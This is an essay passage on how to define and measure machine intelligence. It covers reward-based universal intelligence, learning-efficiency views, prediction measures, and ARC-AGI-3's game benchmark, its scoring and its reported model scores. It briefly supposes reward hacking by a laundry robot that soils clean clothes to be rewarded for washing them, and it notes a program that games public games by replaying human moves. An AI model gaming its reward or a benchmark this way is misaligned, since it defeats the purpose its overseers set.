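An agent's goals are hard to infer from its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on how well the agent pursues them. A man who loses a game of chess may have wanted to win and played badly, wanted to lose and played well, or not cared and moved pieces at random. The 2017 paper proves that any reward function is compatible with a person's behaviour, given a suitable account of how the person chooses. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the simplest explanations include degenerate cases, while those that people find reasonable are complex.

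An external reward avoids these problems. The tester sets the standard, so the agent can't lower it, and nobody has to guess what the agent wants. But the test may score an agent by a goal it doesn't have, as with the child who doesn't care for chocolate.

### Spreading the score over many goals

Another option is to score the agent on many goals and take an average. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel does this with what he calls pragmatic general intelligence. A commenter on the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure* quotes his definition: it is an agent's capability to achieve goals in environments, "relative to prior distributions over goal and environment space". (A further version adjusts for the computing resources used.) In symbols, this amounts to something like

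$$\sum_{\mu}\sum_{g} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g}$$

where ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment, and V is how well policy π achieves the goal there. Goertzel's later overview, *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), still takes Legg and Hutter's agents and environments as its starting point, though it treats their formula as an account of only the goal-achieving aspect of intelligence.

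The choice of weights can change which agent counts as more intelligent. Suppose one robot succeeds at cooking 90 percent of the time and at cleaning 20 percent, and another succeeds at cooking 30 percent of the time and at cleaning 90 percent. If cooking has a weight of 0.8 and cleaning 0.2, the first robot scores 0.76 and the second 0.42. With the weights swapped, the scores are 0.34 and 0.78. A restaurant owner who used the first weights and a hotel owner who used the second would disagree about which robot is more intelligent. Goertzel can accept this because his definition makes intelligence relative to the weights. A weight on cooking is also at least easier to discuss than a reference machine.

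The easily satisfied agent is not a problem for this measure. The goals may include "be content with anything", but every agent gets full marks for that goal, so it adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change the ranking. However, the goals again come from outside the agent, so a robot that could clean but has no inclination to will score badly on cleaning.

The forum post instead suggests averaging over all utility functions, with more weight on simpler ones, when an agent's utility function is unknown. The constant utility function is harmless again, but almost every simple utility function has a slightly more complex counterpart that ranks everything in the opposite order. Whatever raises an agent's score under one lowers it under the other. In a reward-based test, the agent can work out from the rewards which of the two it is facing and change its behaviour. Here it has no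 such information, so a superb maker of paperclips gets credit for the paperclips under one utility function and loses most of it under the reverse. The remaining score depends largely on the weights and is a poor measure of skill.

One could instead average over only the utility functions that fit the agent's behaviour, but a constant utility function fits every agent's behaviour perfectly and is about as simple as one can be.

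The post expressed hope that someone might prove utility functions equivalent to rewards. A commenter replied that they aren't equivalent, because a utility function can depend on states of the world that the agent can't fully observe. The post also called Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward unrealistic. The reply was that without a limit, one might end up comparing infinities.

### A reward taken from the environment

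Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence needs someone to specify the rewards. McCane (2026), in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether that choice has to be arbitrary. He proposes deriving the reward from the environment, through a quantity he calls intervention complexity, so that neither the agent nor the tester chooses the goal. As the name suggests, this quantity concerns what it takes to intervene in the world, and it depends on a resource such as program length, running time or energy. McCane gives it five properties: it comes from the environment, it is universal, minimal and sensitive, and it favours achievement.

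Whether intervention complexity can be calculated depends on the resource being measured. If the resource is the number of actions, a computer can calculate it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. If the resource is program length, the calculation is impossible without an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies answers without computing them. McCane treats the difference between the values with and without an oracle as an exact measure of how much there is to learn.

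He also replaces the single score with two. Competence is how well an agent does compared with the best that an oracle would allow, and learning efficiency is how quickly its competence improves with experience. These scores would help distinguish the two players of the Two Coins Game who could each expect 45 dollars. The player who had to work out the rules improves sharply and ends up playing as well as anyone can, while the careless player stays at about 90 percent of the best possible result throughout.

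McCane's reward doesn't depend on the agent's own preferences, so an agent can't earn it by being easily pleased. The claim that the reward is canonical is more doubtful. McCane defines one reward for each resource and maintains that these rewards need no outside normative input. But the route with the fewest steps may use the most energy, so someone has to decide which resource the test should count. The difficulty with external rewards also remains, because an agent has no more reason to care about intervention complexity than about chocolate.

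### What reward can and cannot express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, reward can express every goal, and the case for replacing it is weaker.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice has a task in mind and Bob does whatever earns the most reward. They ask whether Alice can always choose rewards that make Bob do the task. She can use only Markov rewards, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, which depend on Bob's current situation and action and not on anything earlier. They prove that Alice cannot convey some tasks this way. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where Bob may choose north, south, east or west as long as he sticks to it.

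A smaller version shows why. Bob walks back and forth between two rooms, and in each room he must press a red or a blue button. Alice is happy with red in both rooms or blue in both, but not with a mixture. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for red in the two rooms and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for blue, and let M be the most that Bob can earn in one round trip. Alice needs both of the consistent policies to earn M, so

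$$r_1 + r_2 = M \quad\text{and}\quad b_1 + b_2 = M$$

Adding these together and regrouping gives

$$(r_1 + b_2) + (b_1 + r_2) = 2M$$

The brackets contain Bob's earnings from the two mixed policies. Neither can be more than M, so both must be exactly M, and Bob has no reason to avoid either policy.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were impossible to express. The proportion was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another, and lower when Alice required only that every acceptable policy earn more than every unacceptable one, without also requiring all acceptable policies to earn the same amount. They also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward whenever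 one exists. But even if Alice can express a task in each of several environments separately, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

This limits Markov rewards but has little effect on universal intelligence. In Legg and Hutter's environments, rewards can depend on everything that has happened, so one environment could reward Bob whenever he presses the same colour as last time. Abel and colleagues leave out such rewards partly because they are hard to learn from, since the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

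Bowling and colleagues also object to treating a goal as a list of acceptable policies. If the goal already states what to do in every situation, there is nothing left for intelligence to work out. In one of the 2021 counterexamples, Alice even insists on a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. They start from preferences between histories instead, extend these to gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward can express such a goal if and only if it meets five conditions:

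- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
- Continuity: if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
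- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them, by a factor γ that depends on the step, but can't reverse it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four conditions guarantee a utility function. The fifth, which is new, allows one to build up the utility of a history step by step:

$$u(\text{step, then the rest}) = r(\text{step}) + \gamma(\text{step}) \times u(\text{the rest})$$

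Alice's task with the buttons violates the fifth condition. If Bob pressed red in one room, she prefers red in the next, but if he pressed blue, she prefers blue, so her preference reverses depending on his earlier choice.

Other goals fail earlier in the list, at independence, which rules out some ordinary goals. An example is a taxi firm that wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average energy use per trip to 10 units or less.

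| Route | Average fare | Average energy |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 100 | 12 |
| Main road | 60 | 8 |
| Back streets | 20 | 2 |

The firm prefers the main road to the motorway because the motorway exceeds the energy limit. Suppose it tosses a coin before each trip and takes the back streets on heads. Taking the main road on tails then gives an average fare of 40 and average energy of 5, while taking the motorway gives 60 and 7. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers the motorway. No reward, even one based on the whole history, can reproduce both preferences. Continuity also rules out absolute priorities, such as refusing to accept even a tiny risk to a passenger's life for a faster trip.

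Completeness is the condition philosophers are most likely to reject. Someone might find that justice and mercy can't be compared, which is different from finding them equally good. Abel and colleagues point out in their later *Three Dogmas* paper that accepting the reward hypothesis means leaving out such goals. Hibbard would reply that an agent can't use preferences with gaps to choose a best outcome. This reply is only partly convincing, because a judge who can't rank justice against mercy can still reject a sentence that offers less of both.

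One response is to express reward as several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, with enough numbers, Markov rewards can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including Alice's. Bowling and colleagues' theorem implies that this added freedom requires giving up at least one of the five conditions.

These results limit the benefit of switching from reward to utility. A utility function that evaluates gambles by averaging also needs the first four conditions, so it can't express the taxi firm's goal either. It does add memory, but Legg and Hutter's environments already have that. Optimization power requires only a ranking of outcomes, though the ranking must still be complete and free of circles.

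In practice, the harder problem may be assigning a value to every outcome. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that it is hard to find a meaningful dollar figure for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Anyone writing a utility function for a household robot would also need those figures.

### "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues take the opposite side and propose that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". For example, an animal that needs food and must avoid injury benefits from good perception, because it has to find food and notice dangers such as cliff edges. They explain memory, social skills and language in a similar way. On this view, researchers don't need a separate theory of each ability, because an agent that learns well enough in a rich environment will acquire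 whatever abilities help it get reward.

They also think the choice of reward matters less than people suppose. In a world as complicated as the natural one, even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might have to learn a great deal. They don't guarantee how much experience this would take, and say the speed and extent of learning depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it.

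This is a stronger claim than the reward hypothesis, which is only about expressing goals. Bowling and colleagues observe that the reward hypothesis, combined with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence, implies that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Silver and colleagues add an account of where an agent's abilities come from. Even if they are right, total reward may not be a good measure of those abilities. The pebble collector might learn geology, navigation and how to bargain with rival collectors, but still earn little reward because someone else had already cleared the beach.

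Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about learning, which leaves a large gap. Trying every possible program would eventually produce intelligence too, but nobody would call that a useful explanation. Their claim is interesting only if reward leads to intelligence within a realistic amount of experience, which has to be tested by experiment.

More recent critics question whether reward should be the basic principle at all. Doina Precup co-wrote *Reward is enough*, but Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, now list "reward-is-not-enough" among their keywords. They start from the Markov assumption, that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Where it fails, they argue, maximising reward is no longer justified as the basic principle and misses some of the structure of behaviour. They propose coherence instead. Alice's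 buttons may be a small example of the problem, since neither colour is right in itself and she wants Bob's actions to fit together.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) moves further away from reward and treats agency as a kind of inference. The agent looks for compact explanations of how outcomes depend on the actions it chooses. It updates its beliefs about the world only from the responses it observes, not from its own actions. Ortega argues that purposeful behaviour can emerge from this learning without an objective specified in advance.

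## The view that intelligence is learning or prediction, not goal achievement

Ortega still tries to explain purposeful behaviour. Other researchers think intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns or how well it predicts, not by how well it achieves goals.

*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent that would rate very differently on learning than on goal achievement. The paper lets environments give punishments (rewards below zero) as well as rewards, and defines for every agent a "dual" that treats rewards as punishments and punishments as rewards. In the Two Coins Game with bent coins, a good player counts the heads and learns to guess two, while its dual counts just as carefully but learns to guess none, which is right only 4 percent of the time. If every environment and its reward-reversed twin are equally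 simple on the reference machine, the dual's universal intelligence is the negative of the original's. Alexander and Hutter find this reasonable for a measure of average performance, but they grant that it may conflict with everyday uses of "intelligent" and consider the absolute value as an alternative. Someone who identifies intelligence with learning would rate the two players equally, because both have learned the same thing about the coins.

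### Skill and the cost of learning it

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best-known version of the learning view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Michael Timothy Bennett's account of intelligence as generalisation is similar. Chollet argues that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, because with enough data or built-in knowledge, designers can make a system good at almost any fixed task, as Deep Blue was at chess, without making it better at learning the next one.

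Roughly, his formula is

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, prior knowledge and experience using a measure related to Kolmogorov complexity. For each task, he takes the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill. Generalisation difficulty is the share of this program that one could not get from the simplest solution to the training examples. Prior knowledge is the share that the system had before it started, and experience is the amount of relevant information it took in during training. The full formula also averages over different courses of training and gives some tasks more weight than others.

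Suppose three people learn a card game to the same standard:

| Learner | Difficulty of generalising | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer to cards | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Veteran of a similar game | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Player who has practised every hand in the test | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

The veteran needed half as much practice as the newcomer but gets half the score, because she already knew much of what the game requires. The third player scores nothing, because the test contains nothing new to him. Legg and Hutter's measure also favours quick learners, but it doesn't deduct for what the agent knew at the start, so the veteran's knowledge would simply help her.

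Chollet's formula is no easier to use than theirs. Its complexity terms are uncomputable, and with a language model it is very hard to tell how much of a task's solution was already in the training data.

Efficient learning may also not be what people mean by intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so Chollet's definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. A defender of Chollet could accept this and say that adults have more skill, not more intelligence. That is consistent, but quite different from how most people use the word. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. This looks like a misreading, because the formula gives lower scores to systems that need more experience.

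### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on this idea. The first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, are sets of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The foundation believes that AI developers have since given models skill at these puzzles too, intentionally or not, by training them on large numbers of similar ones. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports an example in which Gemini 3 Deep Think, given a puzzle as grids of numbers, named the correct colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code.

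ARC-AGI-3 uses games instead. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning, and has to find out by trying things and then plan a way to win. Working out the task is a large part of what the designers want to test, whereas in Zentall's experiment the pigeons' misunderstanding of the task spoiled it as a test of memory.

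The designers try to limit the prior knowledge a player needs. The games rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals, and contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers also check that the games differ enough from each other. They regard two games as too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

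There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly work differently. The foundation released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves, much like the replaying agent in Alexander's proof. The foundation's official leaderboard therefore leaves out public scores.

To set a human baseline, the foundation invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game for the first time, and the designers considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level. The baseline for a level is the number of actions that the middle finisher took (the third best of four or five, for example). The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all. The baseline includes only people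 who finished the level, so a person who got stuck on the later levels of many games would score well below 100 percent.

An AI system's score for a level depends on how its number of actions compares with the baseline:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human baseline}}{\text{AI's actions}}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 gets 100 percent, one that takes 20 gets 25 percent, and one that takes 50 gets 4 percent. The foundation stops official runs at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, for example, the fifth counts five times as much as the first.

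An AI that beats the baseline can score up to 115 percent on a level, but no more than 100 percent on the whole game. The equation in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper would allow 132 percent on a level because it applies the limit before squaring. But the paper's text gives 115 percent, and *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual harness for such games and uses the official scorer, also applies the limit after squaring.

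In the April revision of the foundation's paper, the best score at the March 2026 release is 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), that newer model set a record of 30.16 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* followed in September with a score of 62.7 percent for Astra. This was on the foundation's Standard harness, a minimal setup in which a model can carry forward notes of its own choosing. (With a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features, Astra scored much higher still.)

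### What counting actions leaves out

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two are related but differ because a player uses actions both to explore a game and to carry out a plan. Suppose a level takes 20 moves once one knows the rules. A person who explores for 10 moves uses 30 in total, and a model that explores for 20 uses 40. The model needed twice as much exploration, but it scores 56 percent, whereas it would score 25 percent if only exploration counted.

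Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so a model can think for as long as its developers will pay for. Astra's run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Comparing humans and models by money spent would therefore give a very different result from comparing them by moves.

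ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people, even when they solved a game. It now reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, the number of actions it takes is generally within the human range. Much of the score therefore depends on whether a model figures out how the game works.

The score doesn't subtract prior knowledge either, although Chollet's formula does. The foundation tries to address this through the games' design, and keeping most of them private makes the answers hard to memorise. But a model might still have been trained on thousands of similar games. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about six months could reflect better learning, more training on similar games, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

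Some of the difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 may also come from seeing the games rather than learning their rules. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games whose rules players must discover, rewrote five of the public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, though the preview version of that model had scored 0.40 percent on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier than the private ones and some of the spatial puzzles had no exact equivalent in text.

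The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that perception is not what holds models back, because they can solve some of the original games when people supply a suitable strategy. However, the software that supplied the strategy also let the model process earlier frames with code, which may have helped it perceive them.

### Predicting an opponent

Hibbard, who favours using utility functions to instruct machines, proposed a prediction-based measure of intelligence in *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011). He wanted to avoid the large weight that Legg and Hutter give to easy environments.

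Hibbard's test is a guessing game between two programs. In each round, the predictor guesses whether its opponent will choose 0 or 1, and the opponent tries to make the guess wrong. The predictor beats an opponent if all its guesses are right from some point on. He sorts opponents into levels by how much computing time they may use, and the predictor's score is the highest level at which it beats every opponent.

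An opponent that alternates between 0 and 1 needs very little computing time, so it belongs to a low level. An opponent with much more time can compute the predictor's next guess and do the opposite. No predictor can beat such an opponent, so every predictor has a highest level it can reach. Beating a thousand easy opponents does not raise that level, which answers Alexander's complaint about simple environments. To reach a higher level, a predictor has to do more computing than the opponents there can simulate. Hibbard's measure therefore partly measures computing time, which Legg and Hutter prefer to keep separate.

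### Benefiting from predictions

Chen thinks prediction is the right starting point but not enough. He compares six definitions of intelligence using criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap suggested for turning everyday concepts into scientific ones. A good definition should be close to the everyday idea, exact, useful for further research, and simple.

Chen rates reward maximisation high on simplicity but low on closeness to the everyday idea of intelligence. One of his examples is the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. If the tester counts reward at every step, a greedy child who eats at once looks more intelligent than one who waits. If the tester counts reward only at the end, the tester can't tell whether the child who waited foresaw the result or was lucky.

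Chen's point isn't a strong objection to universal intelligence, because the measure already favours agents that look ahead, as in the playground slide example, and averaging over many environments removes most of the luck. It is a stronger objection to a single test with a single result.

Chen's other objections concern the reward itself. He argues that hunger and tiredness are separate needs and that no single number can represent both. People also may not value the reward being measured, since a child may not like marshmallows and someone playing a puzzle game may care more about having fun than about the score. A person's inner satisfaction would be a fairer standard, but nobody can measure it well enough to compare it with a number in a computer. Chen also imagines a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and so deliberately soils clean ones.

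Defining intelligence as prediction avoids some of these problems, because it is fairly easy to check whether a prediction came true. But Chen points out that a weather forecasting system would then count as intelligent. A man who correctly predicts rain but leaves his umbrella at home would also count as just as intelligent as one who makes the same prediction and takes it.

Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He distinguishes spontaneous from reactive prediction. Spontaneous prediction needs no outside trigger. It uses knowledge and reasoning to work out what would happen, as when someone plans a route across a city, and it can be revised as new information arrives. Reactive prediction is the quick recognition that makes a person jump out of the way of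 a truck.

Chen calls the ability to benefit from predictions "gainability". It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting situations would be. Suppose two people both expect a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the local olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune renting them out at harvest time. Their predictions are equally accurate, but Chen would call the second person more intelligent because she thinks of a better use for hers.

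To test a laundry robot, Chen would put it in a simulated world where the tester controls the weather, the forecasts and the amount of washing. The tester asks the robot when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, then checks how wet they are. This separates foresight from luck better than a reward total does. If a robot always leaves the washing out until six and the day stays sunny, the clothes will be dry even though the robot predicted nothing. But the test measures both prediction and dryness, and the two results can conflict. One robot may forecast the weather well but bring the clothes in damp, while another forecasts badly but gets them dry by hanging them under a roof. To rank the robots, someone has to decide how much each result should count.

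Chen concludes that the AI agents now in wide commercial use can't count as intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. The records of Astra's games make the claim about prediction hard to maintain. ARC Prize found that the model kept notes on rules, positions and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, including an ordered series of changes to two mechanisms in one game. In another game, where it had access to coding tools, it wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened. Whether Astra has gainability is less clear, because it is hard to say what would benefit Astra.

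### Whether the goal comes back

Legg and Hutter could reply to all these proposals that a test of learning or prediction needs a rule for deciding when the subject has succeeded. The tester chooses the rule, and could give a reward whenever the subject satisfies it. The test then becomes another set of environments in their framework, in which the subject's goal is to satisfy the rule.

ARC-AGI-3 is open to this reply. The foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests, and describes it as deciding independently what to aim for. But every game has a win condition that its designer chose, and the prompt for AI models includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." A player who would rather make an attractive pattern scores zero, and so does the dual of a good player, however quickly it learned the rules.

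The human testers earned a reward of five dollars for each game they solved, on top of at least 115 dollars for the session. Some rushed through the games and often gave up on hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation attributed this to a misunderstanding of the payment scheme and excluded their sessions. That is a sensible way to get a clean baseline, but the baseline therefore describes people who were trying to do what the foundation wanted.

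Chollet has a partial answer. His formula needs a goal to define each task, and a system must succeed to get a score, but the score depends on how efficiently it learned to do so. Two systems that end up equally good can get very different scores if one needed a thousand times as much practice. The total reward they earned after training would not reflect this difference.

The tester's choice of goal can still decide which learner ranks higher because, as Chen notes, learning curves can cross. Suppose student A gets 90 percent of answers right after 10 hours of study and 95 percent after 40, while student B takes 20 hours to reach 90 percent and 25 to reach 95. A learns twice as efficiently as B if the required standard is 90 percent, but B is more efficient if it is 95 percent.

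Hibbard's measure also sets a goal, guessing correctly, but this goal is the same in every game and doesn't depend on anyone's view of which outcomes are desirable. Its remaining weakness is that the predictor must report what it actually expects. A program that always guessed the opposite of what it expected would score nothing, even though reversing its answers would give excellent predictions. For a fixed sequence, a tester could fix this by scoring how much the guesses reveal about the next digit, whether or not they match it. This would no longer score success, and it would rate an agent and its dual equally.

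Chen's hypothesis is the most open to this objection, because its definition explicitly includes benefit. In the laundry test, the tester decides that dry clothes are the benefit. If benefit depended on the robot's own preferences instead, a robot content with wet clothes would get full marks for gainability, just as the easily satisfied diner outscored the chef. Chen accepts that gainability is partly subjective, and argues that the everyday idea of intelligence is too. He may be right, but he wanted a definition that allowed fair comparisons between people and machines.

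Chen mentions some ways to measure prediction that depend less on what the subject wants. When a repeated sound changes, a person's brain produces an electrical response called mismatch negativity, even if the person isn't paying attention. Researchers can take this as a sign that the brain expected the old sound to continue. With an AI system, they could look for predictions in the model's internal workings. The subject would not have to try to do well, but the tester would still have to choose which predictions to look for. These methods would also leave out gainability, so on Chen's view they would measure only part of intelligence.

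## Whether the measure works for systems that do not want the reward

A reward-based test works as intended only if the subject tries to get the reward. Some subjects want something else, and some act without regard to reward. Language models are harder to classify because what they pursue, if anything, depends on the prompt.

### Wanting the wrong lever

Suppose an agent can press a left or a right lever in each round, and only the left one gives a reward. The reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on, so an agent that always presses left collects 1 in total. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin can expect 0.5. A third agent plans perfectly but wants to press the right lever as often as possible, so it scores 0, even though it would find a way to free the right lever if it jammed and the coin-tosser never would.

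One environment is not a fair test, and universal intelligence includes many. In another environment, only the right-hand lever gives a reward, so the planner gets 1 and the coin-tosser gets 0.5. If the two environments are equally simple, both agents average 0.5. The second environment therefore removes the planner's disadvantage, but the planner still gets no credit for being able to plan.

An agent with a different goal may still collect the reward if it helps achieve that goal. A student who finds mathematics dull may work hard in the exam because she wants to study medicine, so her mark is a reasonable guide to her ability. The planner has no such reason to press left.

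### Why an agent that ignores reward scores zero

Alexander and Hutter prove a general result about agents whose actions never depend on the rewards they receive. Such an agent may still respond to everything else it observes. The proof needs environments that can punish as well as reward, with totals between −1 and 1, and a symmetric reference machine, on which reversing an environment's rewards doesn't change its complexity. It can be set out in five steps:

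1. Every environment has a twin that is identical except that rewards become punishments of the same size, and punishments become rewards.
2. An agent that ignores reward can't tell the twins apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it can expect a total of V in one, it can expect −V in the other.
3. On a symmetric machine the twins have the same complexity K, and therefore the same weight.
4. Together the twins add nothing to the agent's score:

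$$2^{-K}\,V + 2^{-K}\,(-V) = 0$$

5. Every environment in the sum belongs to such a pair or is its own twin. If it is its own twin, V equals −V, so V is 0. The agent's universal intelligence is therefore exactly 0.

Alexander and Hutter give a shorter argument that an agent that ignores reward scores 0 on a symmetric machine. They use the agent's dual, which acts as the original would if rewards and punishments were swapped. On a symmetric machine, the dual's score is the negative of the original's. Swapping rewards and punishments doesn't change what a reward-ignoring agent does, so the agent is its own dual. Its score therefore equals its own negative and must be 0.

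They build a symmetric machine by taking an ordinary one and requiring every program to begin with a keyword, POS or NEG. NEG reverses the rewards, so changing the keyword turns any environment's program into its twin's program without changing the length. On a machine without this symmetry, luck doesn't cancel out. If the lever game had a complexity of 3 and its twin a complexity of 4, an agent that lost 1 in the first and gained 1 in the second would get −1/8 + 1/16 = −1/16 from the pair.

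The theorem applies to some very capable systems. Deep Blue chose its moves from the position on the board, without any reward signal, so its score on a symmetric machine would be exactly 0, the same as a random agent's. For every environment that rewards winning at chess, an equally simple one rewards losing. Deep Blue would win in both, so its rewards would cancel out.

Whether Deep Blue deserves a zero depends on whether the reference machine should be symmetric. Alexander and Hutter argue informally that it should. They consider an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each test and then behaves either as a certain agent or as that agent's dual. Swapping heads and tails turns the coin-tossing agent into its own dual but seems to make no meaningful difference, so both versions should get the same score. If an agent and its dual can share a score only if that score is 0, the coin-tossing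 agent must score 0, and the two agents it imitates must have opposite scores.

That is reasonable if the tester knows nothing about the world. But people set up far more games that reward winning than games that reward losing, which is one reason chess programs are useful. Under a reference machine that reflected this, Deep Blue would score above 0. Alexander and Hutter accept that testers can choose a machine to suit their purpose, and suggest that a machine on which chess environments were especially easy to program would measure chess intelligence.

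An agent that consistently seeks punishment gets a negative score, unless the tester uses the absolute value instead. Alexander and Hutter compare such an agent to someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test. A person guessing on twenty questions would get them all wrong about once in a million attempts, so someone who does so almost certainly knows the answers. They also quote Socrates, who argues in Plato's *Lesser Hippias* that an ignorant person who wants to lie will often tell the truth by accident, and that only someone who knows the truth can lie every time.

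Taking the absolute value gives credit to the agent that seeks punishment, but Deep Blue's score stays at 0.

### The defence that unused intelligence is unobservable

Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence without an objective would be "unobservable" and, more importantly in their view, would have no practical consequence. This defence also covers an agent that has no desire to use its intelligence to affect its environment. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) similarly allow that intelligence may be partly "contemplative", but can't see how to measure it in an agent without goal-driven behaviour, since only actions can be evaluated objectively.

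This is a good defence for an agent that does nothing, because an observer could not distinguish it from an object with no intelligence. But the planner at the levers has a different objective from the tester's, and anyone who saw it free a jammed lever would notice its skill. Deep Blue's skill at chess is also easy to observe. The score misses these abilities because it measures only success at getting reward.

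The claim about practical consequences is also doubtful. A glass that nobody has dropped is still fragile, and a person packing it needs to know that. A system that ignores reward now may respond to it after some training or with a different prompt, so anyone deciding whether to release the system would want to know what it could then do. Legg and Hutter could reply that the changed system follows a new policy and should get a new score. This is consistent with their definition, but it means the old score does not help with the decision.

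### Ability and motivation

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished understanding how to do a task from being motivated to do it in an early draft of *AGI safety from first principles*, his report on the risks of advanced AI. He thought that the idea of intelligence as doing well on many tasks combined the two, and he used the word "intelligence" only for the understanding.

In a later discussion of the report, a commenter gave the example of a child who works through Raven's matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes, without much interest. People usually want "intelligence" to describe what the child could do, but Legg and Hutter's definition counts only the result. Ngo replied that in their framework the reward builds the goal into the environment, so each environment amounts to a task. This describes the framework accurately, but the definition would still underrate a child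 who did worse than they could have because they were bored.

The commenter also wanted a definition that left open whether being smarter is always good for an agent. For instance, people might trust a card player more if they were sure he couldn't count cards. If intelligence is defined as whatever brings in the most reward across all environments, it can't be a disadvantage overall. Ngo agreed that a definition based on mental processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful, though he thought starting with behaviour had been sensible.

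Psychologists commonly distinguish a person's maximal capacity from their everyday behaviour. Gignac and Szodorai (2024, *Defining intelligence*) define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and thought. They define artificial intelligence the same way, with computational algorithms in place of perception and thought. They criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for leaving out novelty and maximal capacity. As evidence that capacity differs from everyday behaviour, they cite a correlation of only about 0.45 between people's overall intelligence and how much they typically engage in intellectual activity, which means that differences in intelligence account for about a fifth of the variance in engagement.

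Gignac and Szodorai's definition would give the bored child the right kind of credit, but their practical test might not. The test is a standardised task that the subject has never seen, with answers that experts agree on. It measures what the subject did that day, which may be less than the subject's maximum. They think programmers set a machine's goal, as when they give a chess program the goal of winning. This is a fair description of Deep Blue, but it is less clear that a language model fully adopts whatever goal its user writes down.

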